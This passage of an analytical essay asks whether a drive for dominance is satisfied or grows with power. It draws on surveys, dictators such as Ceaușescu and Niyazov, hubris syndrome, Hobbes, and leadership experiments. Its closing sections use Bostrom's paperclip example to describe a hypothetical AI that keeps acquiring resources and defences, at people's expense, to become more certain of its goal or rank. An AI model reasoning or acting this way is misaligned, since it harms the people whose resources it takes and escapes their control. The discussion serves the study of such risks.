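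The survey is weaker evidence on whether the limit moves. If people's targets rose with their wealth, we might expect people in richer countries to want more, but Bain and Bongiorno found no relationship between the amount people wanted and their country's economic development. That suggests the limits don't depend only on what people are used to. Still, the participants were imagining sums far larger than almost any of them had, and someone who says 10 million would be enough might say 30 million after receiving it. Asking people who have already reached the amount they once named would give better evidence.

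The participants who wanted unlimited money were also the ones who cared most about power. What this minority would do may therefore matter more to the question of dominance than what most people would do. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment also found a minority whose attitude differed from the rest, as did Golden's and Mutovina's experiments with mice.

### After the highest prize

Mathematicians who win the Fields Medal come closer to showing what happens after a real and lasting victory. The medal is the best-known prize in mathematics and goes only to people under about 40. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists' output declined as they shifted time from writing papers to studying unfamiliar topics.

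The groups had been alike until then, so the decline probably had something to do with the medal, and not only with age or the kind of person who wins. Medallists published less after winning, which is what we would expect if the desire for recognition has a setpoint and mathematicians write papers partly to satisfy that desire. If every honour strengthened the wish for the next one, we might expect them to work harder at what had won them the prize.

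Other explanations fit the decline as well. Papers may have been a means to the medal, and a mathematician who has won it or passed the age limit no longer has that reason to publish. Or the medal may have given its winners the freedom to work on whatever interested them, much as autonomy did for participants in the experiments on power. Ambition could also explain the decline, since a mathematician at the top of one field might take up another in order to be first there too. Borjas and Doran measured output, which can fall while ambition stays the same.

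The comparison with dominance is also a loose one, because a medal stays won, whereas deference has to keep coming.

### Who gets to the top

Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports a survey by Lammers, then at Tilburg University, and researchers from the University of Groningen that compared people at different levels of seniority. About a thousand highly educated readers of *Intermediair*, a Dutch careers magazine, replied. People in senior positions wanted power less than the researchers had expected, given the popular belief that having power makes people want more of it.

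Ambitious people try harder for promotion, so we would expect senior staff to want power more than their juniors do, even if having it didn't change how much they wanted it. If they don't, having power may have reduced a desire that was stronger when they started. But the readers were describing their own wishes, and people may be reluctant to admit to wanting power, perhaps especially if they already have some.

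Selection would matter far more over a long climb. Suppose that 20% of people always want the next position up, that the other 80% have a limit, and that at each level half of the remaining people with a limit decide they have enough. If everyone who still wants promotion has the same chance of getting it, the always-wanting group makes up 33% of those left after one promotion, 67% after three and 89% after five. Nobody's desire for power grows in this example, but someone who studied only the people at the top would find that nearly all of them always wanted more, and might conclude that power had made them that way.

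Holding power could still change people's desires without making them want more power. According to Guinote's (2016) review of research on the psychology of power, power makes people want things more and pursue goals more intensely in areas they consider important. A minister who cares about railways would then want railways more, and one who cares about being obeyed would want obedience more. Power would strengthen the second minister's drive for dominance, as a ratchet requires. Whether the drive would stay at its new height or fall back when the power ended is a separate question.

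Most experiments on power are too short to detect a slow change in a person's setpoint, the amount of power that satisfies them. Participants recall an event for a few minutes or decide how strangers divide a small payment. If dominance worked like cocaine in Keramati's model, years in office would raise the setpoint, but it would look fixed during an afternoon in a laboratory. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a desire for power can be satisfied than that it would stay satisfied after decades in power.

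## Why did the demands of some rulers keep growing?

Some rulers have held nearly complete power for twenty years. That is long enough to see a slow change in what a ruler wants, if we can separate it from changes in what he could get, what others offered him and what he feared. In the best-known cases, all of these changed together.

### Two long reigns

Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania from 1965 to 1989. Saparmurat Niyazov ruled Turkmenistan, first a Soviet republic and then an independent state, from 1985 to 2006. For most of that time, neither faced a serious rival.

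| Time in power | Ceaușescu, from March 1965 | Niyazov, from December 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 years | Becomes head of state as well as party leader (1967) | Becomes president (1990) |
| 5 to 10 years | Tightens control over culture after visiting China and North Korea (1971); takes a new office of president, with a sceptre (1974) | Takes the name Türkmenbaşy (1993); a referendum cancels the next election (1994) |
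| 10 to 15 years | Turns his 60th birthday into a national celebration (1978) | Puts up a gilded statue of himself that turns to face the sun (1998); becomes president for life (1999) |
| 15 to 20 years | Starts building a gigantic palace in Bucharest (1984) | Publishes his book, the *Ruhnama* (2001); renames the months (2002) |
| Over 20 years | Falls to an uprising (1989) | Dies in office (2006) |

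Ceaușescu began as one leader among several. Another man was head of state until the end of 1967, and the prime minister until 1974, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, was older and more experienced. Ceaușescu became popular in August 1968, when he condemned the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. The extravagant public praise came mostly after his 1971 tour, on which he watched crowds perform for Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung. When he took up his sceptre, the painter Salvador Dalí sent a mocking telegram congratulating him, and the party newspaper printed it as if it were sincere. His titles, according to Inside Story, included "the Giant of the Carpathians" and "the Source of Our Light". In the 1980s he rationed food and heating to pay off foreign loans while he cleared part of old Bucharest for the palace.

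Niyazov's new name meant "head of the Turkmen", and he also gave it to a port city. Schools taught the *Ruhnama*, a mixture of history, moral advice and autobiography, and people had to study it to get a driving licence. In 2002 he named January after himself and April after his mother. He told a foreign interviewer that he disliked seeing his picture and statues in the streets, but that the people wanted them.

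Both men's demands kept growing after they had beaten their rivals, which is evidence against a setpoint fixed at some ordinary level of respect. Niyazov ran unopposed in 1992 and claimed 99.5% of the vote, ten years before he renamed the months. We can't tell from the dates whether the cause was a moving setpoint or a ratchet. We would need to know whether Niyazov was content for a while after each new honour or immediately wanted another, but nobody close to him kept a reliable record.

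### Rulers who gave up power

Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator of Rome with no fixed end to his term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rewrote the laws to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned, probably within three years. Ancient writers were amazed that he walked around the Forum as a private citizen.

Sulla's desire for power may have been satisfied, or he may have wanted power only to restore the Senate. But he had also settled tens of thousands of his veterans in Italy and freed 10,000 slaves who owed him loyalty, so he could still get his way without an office. According to Plutarch's life of Sulla, the day before Sulla died, he heard that a local magistrate was withholding a public debt, hoping Sulla would die first. Sulla sent for the man and had servants strangle him.

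Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284, after fifty years in which soldiers had killed one emperor after another. Ancient historians blame him for making visitors kneel and kiss the hem of his robe, so the deference he required grew during his reign too. He may have demanded it more for protection than for pleasure, because an ambitious officer would find it harder to imagine replacing an emperor who seemed more than human.

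After a serious illness, Diocletian abdicated on 1 May 305 and made his co-emperor, Maximian, do the same. Lactantius, a Christian writer who hated Diocletian, says that a junior colleague, Galerius, bullied him into it. If so, the abdication is poor evidence that Diocletian's drive for power had been satisfied, but coercion doesn't explain why he refused to return when others asked him to in 308. By one ancient account, he told them to come and see the vegetables he had planted. Maximian had held the same title for nearly as long but evidently still wanted power. He returned to it within two years and tried to seize it again in 310.

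Lee Kuan Yew is a disputed case. He was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and his party won every seat in parliament in four successive elections between 1968 and 1980. He discouraged statues of himself and stepped down without having lost an election. But he stayed in the cabinet for another 21 years, as senior minister and then as "minister mentor", and his son became prime minister in 2004. In 1988 he told the country that if he felt something going wrong, he would get up even from his grave. Lee apparently cared little for displays of deference. It is harder to tell whether his desire to get his way was ever satisfied, because his successors seldom tried to go against him.

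### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, thinks that power itself can change a leader's personality. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a study of US presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years, in which they defined a "hubris syndrome". Gerald Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists its 14 symptoms. Five of them don't appear among the official criteria for any personality disorder:

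- identifying oneself with the nation or organization
- using the royal "we"
- being certain that history or God will vindicate one's actions
- acting restlessly and impulsively
- letting moral conviction override practicality, cost and outcome

The other nine overlap with recognized personality disorders, mostly narcissistic personality disorder. They include using power for self-glorification, excessive self-confidence, contempt for others and loss of contact with reality. A diagnosis requires at least three of the 14, including at least one of the five above, in someone who has held substantial power for some time. Four leaders could therefore all have the syndrome with no two sharing a symptom.

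In *Hubris syndrome*, Owen (2008) says that leaders are more likely to develop the syndrome the longer they hold power and the more power they have, and that the symptoms usually fade after they lose it. He identifies the syndrome in David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. These are only about one in nine of the roughly 36 British and American heads of government in the century to 2008. Thatcher and Blair were the longest-serving British prime ministers of the period, which fits the link with time in office. But Owen's four don't include Franklin Roosevelt, who was president for twelve years, and do include Lloyd George, who was prime minister for less than six.

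Success may change rulers more than time in power does. Owen says in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators* that the personalities of Thatcher and Blair changed after several years in power, but he dates Blair's change to the Kosovo war of 1999, only two years after Blair took office. Lloyd George was conciliatory during the First World War, but by 1922, after winning it, he was notorious for arrogance. Richard Nixon's case is less clear. Gerald Russell reports strong signs of hubris syndrome after Nixon's landslide re-election in 1972, but Nixon's mental state got worse over the following months as impeachment approached, so fear could explain as much as success. By early 1975, a few months after he resigned, his health was improving.

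If hubris fades after a leader leaves office, it behaves like a drive that decays when the victories stop, but the evidence that it fades is weak. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, knows of no study that has systematically followed the course of the syndrome, and says anecdotes suggest that the lack of self-criticism often persists. A leader out of office also has fewer chances to be reckless or show contempt, so the symptoms could disappear even if the wish to dominate stayed the same.

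The syndrome also differs from a strong dominance drive. Selten counts 12 of its 14 criteria as grandiosity, which is largely about what leaders believe about themselves. A leader who has won three elections might become overconfident, as an animal in a linear-updating model does, without wanting to dominate people more than before. Contempt comes closer to a desire to subordinate others, but someone can despise people without wanting to rule them.

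### Diagnosis from a distance

Psychiatrists can't normally examine leaders. Selten regards this as the main obstacle to validating the syndrome, because people who have it are very unlikely to cooperate. The American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule also bars its members from diagnosing public figures they haven't examined. The rule is named after Barry Goldwater because psychiatrists publicly judged his mental health when he ran for president in 1964. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) argue in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule is outdated and rests on dubious scientific assumptions, in part because it overlooks what the record of a person's life can reveal. That record is much fuller for a prime minister than for most patients.

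But that record includes how things turned out. Freedman (2011) points out in *Mental states and political decisions* that Thatcher took an enormous gamble by fighting for the Falklands in 1982, which people would see as reckless if she had lost. Nobody has a neutral way to judge when confidence becomes "excessive". If observers apply the label mostly after a disaster, the sample will leave out leaders whose ambitions grew and who succeeded.

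Gerald Russell summarizes two objections to treating the syndrome as a medical matter. The psychiatrist Séamus Mac Suibhne argues that leaders growing out of control are a political problem, not a disease, and Simon Wessely warns against pejorative labels for people whose behaviour is difficult. Power could strengthen the drive for dominance whether or not the syndrome counts as an illness. Owen's choice of cases does matter, because he built the definition from them and is a politician who knew Blair personally.

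### What leaders' speeches reveal

Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, analysed transcripts of Thatcher and Blair, and of John Major, whom they classed as free of the syndrome. They measured how often each used "we" relative to "I", which words became more or less common with time in office, and how unpredictable their language was. The unpredictability of Thatcher's and Blair's language rose consistently during periods that the researchers regarded as hubristic.

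The pronoun comparison fits Owen's account less well than it first seems to. Thatcher and Blair used "we" relative to "I" more than Major did throughout their terms, so the difference was there from the start and can't be the result of holding office. In Blair's speeches, "I", "me" and "sure" were also among the words that increased most over time, which suggests growing certainty but a move away from the royal "we". Owen was one of the study's authors, and with only three prime ministers, almost any difference between two of them and the third could look like a symptom.

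*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) followed leaders over several terms, analysing 454 short replies and interventions in the Hungarian parliament between 1998 and 2018. These were chosen because speechwriters were unlikely to have prepared them. Hungarian speakers usually drop the subject pronoun and mark the subject with the verb ending, so the researchers counted both pronouns and verb endings.

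| Prime minister and term | "We" as a share of first-person pronouns | Plural share of first-person verbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |

Both men used the first-person plural significantly more in their second terms. Its use did not rise further in Orbán's third term, and the share for verbs fell slightly, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. If "we" measured a drive for dominance, this would look like a drive that grew and then leveled off, even though Orbán kept winning. He won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and again in 2014, though he lost the second in a by-election in 2015. If each victory increased the drive, use of the plural would have risen again after 2014.

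However, "we" probably doesn't measure that. A re-elected prime minister has a government's record to defend, and may say "we" to mean its ministers. The study's other two prime ministers served for about two years or less, so it has no modest leader with a second term for comparison. Gyurcsány's 23% is also based on only 26 pronouns, six of them plural. Because his share rose without a two-thirds majority, Magyari and colleagues suspected that a long time in office matters, as well as the amount of power.

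### Measuring a ruler's power year by year

*Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (Sumner and Gandhi, 2020) tries to measure how much power dictators hold in each year of their rule. A new dictator depends on members of the elite who could also remove him, and dictators who get through this critical period are more likely to survive. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) links a leader's ability to gain power at the expense of the group that installed him to divisions within that group. If its members can't act together, they can't credibly threaten to oust him, and he can ignore their wishes.

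A leader's power can't be observed directly, so both measures use a statistical model to estimate it for each year from facts that can be, much as an exam uses answers to estimate ability. Geddes, Wright and Frantz use facts such as whether the leader controls the security services, created the ruling party himself, promotes people for loyalty or has his own paramilitary force. Sumner and Gandhi use some of the same facts, and also whether his relatives hold office.

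Power measured like this is likely to level off, whatever the leader wants. Suppose an index has eight yes-or-no questions and a dictator scores eight by his tenth year. His score can't rise after that, even if he goes on to rename the months. Niyazov already led the only legal party in the 1990s, so he would have scored close to the top before he made his most extravagant demands. The indices can show when a leader stopped needing permission, but they aren't designed to show what he did afterwards.

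The average power of dictators could also rise with time in office even if no individual dictator gained any. Imagine that half of all dictators have a power score of 3 for their whole careers and the other half a score of 7, and that the weak ones have a 10% chance of losing office each year and the strong ones 3%. New dictators would average 5. Those still in office after twenty years would average about 6.3, because more of the weak ones would have lost office. To learn whether individual dictators gain power, researchers have to compare each one with his own earlier years.

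### Courtiers who outbid one another

Praise for a ruler can grow more extravagant without the ruler asking for it. The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls this "flattery inflation". *The Real Inflation Crisis* (2021), a blog post about his work, explains that courtiers show loyalty by praising the leader in false or embarrassing terms, which a disloyal person would be less willing to do. Once everyone does this, the usual absurd praise no longer sets anyone apart, so whoever wants to stand out has to go further.

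Suppose a ruler has ten ministers and each year dismisses the one who praises him least. To be safe, each minister aims to praise him a tenth more than the average of the year before. After ten years the praise is about 2.6 times as strong, and after twenty about 6.7 times. The ruler has followed the same rule throughout, and he may not enjoy praise at all.

Fear can keep a ruler's demands growing. Victoria University of Wellington's *Cult of personality*, on Márquez's research, describes subordinates who are too frightened to point out a leader's failings, even when their silence may eventually bring him down. Freedman likewise says that supreme leadership isolates people from the effects of their decisions and encourages their advisers to flatter them.

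This would explain many of Ceaușescu's titles, which poets, editors and party officials had good reason to invent. It is a weaker explanation for decisions that only the ruler could make. No official could have designed a national palace on that scale, or kept building it through years of food shortages, without Ceaușescu's support, and he often visited the site to order changes. He could also have stopped the praise from escalating by rewarding restraint, as Lee's rejection of statues suggests.

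Flattery inflation can also change the ruler's drive. If he gets used to whatever praise he receives, each round raises the level he regards as normal, and a return to last year's compliments would feel like an insult. The courtiers would then start the growth, and his own rising expectations would continue it. A minister whose loyalty the ruler could confirm in some other way could test this by no longer escalating his praise, though few were probably willing to. A ruler who wanted only proof of loyalty wouldn't mind, but one whose idea of normal had risen would.

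### Not knowing who is loyal

The economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma" is a practical reason for a ruler to demand more. The more people fear a dictator, the more they hide their opposition, and the less he knows about how much support he has. He can respond with more repression, which makes his information worse, or buy loyalty by paying supporters more than any rival could.

Suppose a dictator believes that 70% of his officials are loyal. All the loyal ones applaud his speeches, but so do 90% of the disloyal ones, because they are afraid. Applause therefore raises his estimate that an official is loyal only from 70% to 72%. He then asks officials to denounce a friend, which 90% of the loyal ones and half of the disloyal ones will do. An official who complies is now 81% likely to be loyal. But if fear spreads and 85% of the disloyal officials learn to comply, the estimate falls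 to 71%, and he needs a harsher test.

A ruler's demands can grow even if he only wants to know whom he can trust. Ceaușescu's last weeks show how little he had learned from demonstrations of loyalty. A party congress unanimously re-elected him in November 1989. On 21 December he called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had public support, and part of the crowd booed. He fled the next day.

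The dilemma best explains demands that separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Renaming January hardly does that, because disloyal people can use the new name as easily as loyal ones. The dilemma explains purges and oaths better than monuments, and it doesn't explain why a ruler would choose tests that glorify him when he might learn more from others, such as a dangerous posting.

### The same appetite with fewer limits

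A ruler may have wanted everything from the beginning and asked for it only once nobody could refuse. Maurer retired in March 1974, the same month Ceaușescu was inaugurated as president. Niyazov needed Moscow's approval until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and he took the name Türkmenbaşy two years later.

Thatcher's career offers a better test, because her supposed hubris fell as well as rose. Garrard and colleagues place its first appearance after the Falklands victory. It then subsided, and returned after William Whitelaw, the deputy who had often restrained her, left the government in January 1988. Accumulation with decay predicts a gradual decline after a victory. The return fits the loss of Whitelaw's restraint, but it could also reflect another victory, since Thatcher had won her third general election seven months before he left. Her colleagues forced her out in 1990, which would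 have been harder to do to a dictator.

A leader's inner restraint could weaken too. *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025) uses brain imaging and studies of brain-damaged patients to identify the prefrontal cortex as a crucial region. Damage there can make people impulsive and tactless. If years of power had a similar but milder effect, a leader would act on desires he had previously held back, and observers would see his demands grow even though his desires were no stronger. This is speculative, since nobody has scanned a sample of heads of government before and after they took office.

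If the appetite is constant and only the limits change, demands should jump when a limit disappears and then level off. Ceaușescu's history roughly fits this pattern until 1974. Niyazov's fits less well, because the honours continued for more than a decade after Moscow's control ended. A plausible reason is that limits disappear gradually, as older colleagues retire and gas revenue comes in. But allowing for gradual change makes the constant-appetite explanation hard to refute, since some limit has usually just weakened whenever a ruler asks for more.

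### The rulers people remember

Niyazov and Ceaușescu are famous because their demands grew so much. Imagine 200 rulers who each reign for twenty years, and whose demands rise or fall each year by coin toss. On average, about one of them would have at least 16 years of increase. A historian who wrote about that ruler alone would mistake chance for a steadily growing appetite. Real demands aren't coin tosses, but the example shows that a single striking career can establish little.

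The known examples of rulers who stopped are also subject to selection bias. Sulla and Diocletian are memorable because so few Roman rulers gave up power voluntarily, while a ruler who quietly stopped asking for new honours in his twelfth year would attract little attention. A fair estimate would need a list of long-serving rulers chosen without regard to their behaviour, with a dated record of each one's demands. Selten proposes similar studies of hubris syndrome, in which researchers would follow successful young politicians over time, or experts would monitor every head of government in office for more than eight or ten years.

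Hereditary monarchs would be a useful addition, because they gain power without defeating anyone. If victories strengthen the drive for dominance, founders of dynasties should increase their demands more than heirs who reign equally long. If having power strengthens it instead, the two groups should differ little.

### How much of the growth was the ruler's own

The evidence supports a persistent drive for dominance in some rulers better than a growing one. Niyazov ordered honours that brought him no obvious security or information, at a time when nobody was contesting his rank. He must have wanted or at least enjoyed them, and that desire hadn't faded after sixteen years. But the same desire could have produced most of the growth in his demands without getting any stronger, because he had ambitious courtiers and nobody left who could refuse him.

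Niyazov's 2002 calendar is the strongest candidate for real growth in the drive, because the limits on him had already been weak for a decade. But it could have been an old wish that he acted on late, or an official's proposal that he accepted. In these cases, the drive itself could account for none of the growth in demands, and the record doesn't set a useful upper limit on its share. The measured series doesn't support a ratchet either, because Orbán's use of "we" stopped rising after his second term.

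All of these rulers could be challenged. Ceaușescu's army changed sides, and a firing squad shot him on 25 December 1989. Niyazov reported an attempt on his life in November 2002 and regularly dismissed or jailed his ministers. Many of the emperors before Diocletian had been killed, and Sulla had veterans to protect him even in retirement. Fear could have kept any of these rulers demanding more, as Thomas Hobbes argued it would for a person who wanted only to keep what he had. The experiments in which autonomy reduced the desire for power can't settle the matter, because an absolute ruler takes orders from no one but can still be killed.

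## Can fear of losing rank keep a satisfied victor expanding?

A ruler who wants no more than he has may still attack his neighbours, because he is afraid they will take it from him. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes uses this fear to explain much of human ambition. He attributes to everyone a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He says people sometimes seek more power even when they don't hope for greater pleasure and would be content with moderate power, because they can't otherwise secure the power and means to live well that they already have.

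Hobbes says people want to be sure of enjoying a thing in the future, not just to enjoy it once. Other people can take it away, so keeping it requires power, and how much is enough depends on how much the others have. The others reason the same way and add to their own power, so an amount that was enough last year may not be enough now.

Hobbes's king could keep fighting without his drive for dominance ever growing. He could enjoy his position exactly as much after each war as before it, and he would stop fighting if he could keep it some other way. But his campaigns would look much like those of a king whose drive grew with each victory. The two would behave differently if someone offered them a frontier that no army could cross. The frightened king would accept it and disband his army, while the other would still want the next war.

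Hobbes thought fear was only one reason kings keep conquering. He writes that kings work to secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad, and that once they have done so, a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration for their skill in an art. So he thought a king could become secure, and that a secure king might go on conquering for fame or might stop and enjoy what he had, as Cineas advised Pyrrhus to do.

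In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes traces the fear to a rough equality between people. Even a weak man can kill a strong one by plotting or by joining with others, so anyone who holds good land can expect others to unite and take it from him. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires, which forces their more moderate neighbours to expand as well. A small minority could have this effect. If one ruler in five enjoys conquest in this way, a king with ten neighbours has an 89% chance of living next to at least one such ruler, and he may not know which one it is.

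### Leaders who could lose their position

Psychologists have tested something like the offer of a safe frontier by telling some leaders that they can't lose their position. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments that did this to study whether leaders use power for their group or for themselves. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the design. Leaders could direct a group task, evaluate the other members and decide how much each would be paid. The researchers told some leaders that their role was fixed, and others that roles could change depending on how everyone performed, without saying how the change would happen or who would decide it. In a third condition, all members had equal authority. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on dominance motivation, with items such as "I like to give orders and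 get things going".

In one experiment, the experimenter mentioned that a member of the group was especially good at the puzzle they were about to build. The leader could make this person the director, the builder or the timer, who only held a stopwatch. Leaders who scored high on dominance motivation and could lose their position tended to make that person the timer. In another experiment, too many people had supposedly turned up, and these leaders sent the skilled member away and kept one the experimenter had described as inept. In a third, they kept most of the best clues to themselves. Each choice protected the leader's rank but probably hurt the group's performance.

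Leaders with equally high scores didn't behave this way when their role was fixed. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does. The leaders who couldn't lose their role had the best opportunity to hold a talented subordinate down just for the enjoyment of it, but they chose to help the group instead, which fits a drive with a setpoint.

Later experiments by the same researchers examined what the insecure leaders feared. In one, participants arranged two chairs for themselves and a skilled partner. Those who scored high on dominance motivation and could lose the leadership put the chairs about 5 inches apart, compared with about 25 inches in groups with equal authority, and the more threatening they found the partner, the closer they put the chairs. In others, leaders limited how many messages a skilled subordinate could exchange with the rest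 of the group, or paired the subordinate with someone that person was unlikely to get along with. Maner and Case compare this to alpha chimpanzees, which charge at pairs of subordinate males they find grooming each other because the two could join forces to overthrow them.

Maner and Mead's leaders did not exclude the skilled member or withhold what they knew when their group was competing against another group, presumably because they needed the help. An outside rival can therefore give a ruler a reason to treat capable subordinates better. An agent that has beaten every outside rival loses that reason but still has subordinates.

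These experiments are better evidence for the fear than for the expansion that Hobbes thought would follow. The leaders defended a position they already had, and nobody offered them a larger group to lead. All the studies come from one research programme, and the leaders held power only for the length of a laboratory session. The questionnaire may also partly measure a wish to be in charge of things, which Suessenbach and colleagues distinguish from a wish to coerce people.

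### Stress at the top

Knight and Mehta (2016), in *Hierarchy stability moderates the effect of status on stress and performance*, varied both rank and how secure it was. They randomly assigned 118 students to be a manager or a builder in a puzzle task, but told the managers that their leadership skills had earned them the role. The manager would direct the builder's work and decide how to split some bonus money. Before the puzzle, each student gave a five-minute speech to a panel about their qualifications for a job and then did five minutes of mental subtraction. The researchers told half the students that their performance could change their role and the other half that it could not.

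In *Psychosocial and Endocrine Antecedents of Responses to Social-Evaluative Stress* (Knight, 2017), managers who could lose the role had larger rises in cortisol and testosterone than managers who couldn't. The difference in security accounted for about 14% of the variation in the managers' cortisol response and 16% of the variation in their testosterone response. Forty minutes after the test, both hormones were still higher relative to baseline in the insecure managers than in the secure ones. Builders responded about the same whether or not their role could change. The speech had higher stakes for everyone in the unstable condition, but only the people with something to lose reacted more strongly.

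Managers felt more in control than builders when the roles were fixed, but not when the roles could change. This bears on the finding that autonomy reduces the desire for power, because a high position that someone can take away at any moment may not provide much of the control people want from it.

The result also complicates the evidence on hormones and winning, because the managers' testosterone rose although they hadn't beaten anyone, and it rose more when they had a rank to defend. A testosterone rise in a dominant animal or a successful politician could therefore come from a threat rather than the pleasure of the last victory. In a second experiment in Knight's dissertation, men received testosterone or a placebo before the same kind of stress test. Testosterone increased their cortisol response and negative feelings, particularly in men who scored high on dominance. If that holds up,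 people with the strongest drive for dominance may also react most strongly to the possibility of losing rank.

Measurements of the heart and blood vessels support the same conclusion. *Neuroendocrine and cardiovascular responses to shifting status*, a review by Scheepers and Knight (2019), distinguishes two reactions to a demanding task. In a "challenge" reaction, the blood vessels relax and the heart pumps more blood. In a "threat" reaction, the vessels tighten and the heart works harder without pumping much more. In *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers studied pairs of people working together on a task. When the difference in power was stable, the powerful member showed challenge and the other showed threat. When it was unstable, the reactions were reversed.

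None of these studies measured whether frightened people try to gain more power. In Knight and Mehta's study, insecure managers did no better than insecure builders in the speech, and people whose testosterone rose more tended to perform worse. Scheepers and Knight knew of no research on how long hierarchies usually stay unstable, so it is unclear how long a ruler's fear would last after the threat that caused it had passed.

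### What an extra margin of safety is worth

Hobbes's argument becomes more precise if we put a price on safety. Suppose that being on top pays an agent 1 unit of reward per period, and that each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. If the agent could never lose its position, the position would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which adds up to 100. Now suppose that in each period it has a 1% chance of permanent overthrow. The next period's reward counts for 0.99 because of the delay, and the agent has only a 99% chance of still being there to collect it, so it is worth 0.9801. The total is then

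1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

A 1% risk therefore halves the value of the position. The table gives the same calculation for smaller risks and for more patient agents.

| Chance of overthrow per period | Value if delay multiplies rewards by 0.99 | Value if delay multiplies rewards by 0.999 | Value if delay doesn't matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
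| 0.01% | 99 | 909 | 10,000 |
| Zero | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |

For the agent in the second column, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth 41 units, the next tenfold cut is worth 8, and removing the rest is worth 1. Each improvement is worth less than the one before but still worth something, so the agent stops only if it has to give something up for safety. If it gives up 2 units for each tenfold cut, it makes two cuts and stops, because removing all the remaining risk is worth only about 1.

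How soon the gains become negligible depends on the agent's patience. Risk reduces the value of the future much as impatience does, so an agent that discounts the future by 1% per period has little reason to care about a risk far below 1%. It would gain only 1 unit by removing a 0.01% risk, while the agent in the third column, which discounts by 0.1%, would gain 91. For an agent that doesn't discount at all, the gains increase, because every tenfold cut in risk makes its position ten times as valuable.

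For example, suppose that the risk of overthrow is inversely proportional to the agent's size, so that doubling its territory halves the risk. An agent that starts with a 1% risk must grow to ten times its original size to reach 0.1%, and to a hundred times to reach 0.01%. If it loses 0.1 units each time it adds territory equal to its original size, an agent that discounts by 1% stops at about 30 times that size. If it loses 0.01 units, it stops at about 98 times. Although it still gets exactly 1 unit per period from being on top, someone who saw only its borders would conclude that it had an enormous appetite.

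That calculation assumes that conquest makes the conqueror safer, which is often false. Suppose an agent has ten rivals, each with a 0.1% chance per period of overthrowing it, or about 1% in total. If conquest halves the danger from each rival, the value of the agent's position rises from 50 to about 67. If conquered rivals revolt and become twice as dangerous, the value falls to about 34, and a frightened agent that understood this would leave its neighbours alone. Hobbes wrote that someone who has done another person more harm than he can make up for comes to hate his victim, because he must expect either revenge or forgiveness. A conqueror has many such victims, and his fear of them could give him a reason to go on subduing people who had never threatened him before.

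### The agent that wanted ten paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about machines in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but his version doesn't require rivals. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes it with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there really are ten than by doing nothing. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

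The argument depends on the agent judging plans by their expected value. If it assigns a value of 1 to ten paperclips existing and 0 to any other outcome, a plan's expected value is the probability that ten exist. Suppose the agent is 99% sure after its first count, and each recount halves its remaining doubt. After twenty recounts the chance that it is wrong is about one in a hundred million, and a twenty-first would still raise the expected value. The agent may also suspect that its memory is false or its sensors are faulty, and it can reduce those doubts by building better sensors, more computers to check the results, and defences around all of them.

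An agent whose goal is to hold the top rank can still doubt whether its subjects really obey and go on testing them, much as a dictator who can't tell loyalty from fear keeps demanding new proofs. The agent wants nothing beyond that rank, but the probability that it holds the rank can always be a little higher. A fixed goal therefore doesn't limit what the agent does to be sure it has achieved it.

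A penalty for recounting can stop this agent too. If each recount lowers its score by one ten-thousandth, it stops after six, because the seventh would gain it less than that. But an agent that cares only about having ten paperclips loses nothing by using up a country's electricity. Effort, boredom or pity might restrain a human ruler, but they could restrain the machine only if they were part of its goal.

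The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of agent. Hunger, for example, falls after a meal because of signals from the body, whether or not the person is certain they are full. If a drive for dominance worked like that, an agent that felt secure would stop, even if it could make itself slightly safer by continuing. But people who have eaten still fill their cupboards, because they know they'll be hungry tomorrow. A drive that switches off can still lead to endless accumulation if the agent, like the simulated animals in Keramati and Gutkin's model, plans ahead to keep its drive low.

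### Could an unchallengeable agent be certain?

An agent certain that it could never lose its position would have no reason to expand out of fear, though such certainty is hard to get. With zero risk, the position is worth 100, and nothing the agent does could raise that. Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equal wouldn't apply to it either, since no plot or alliance could defeat it.

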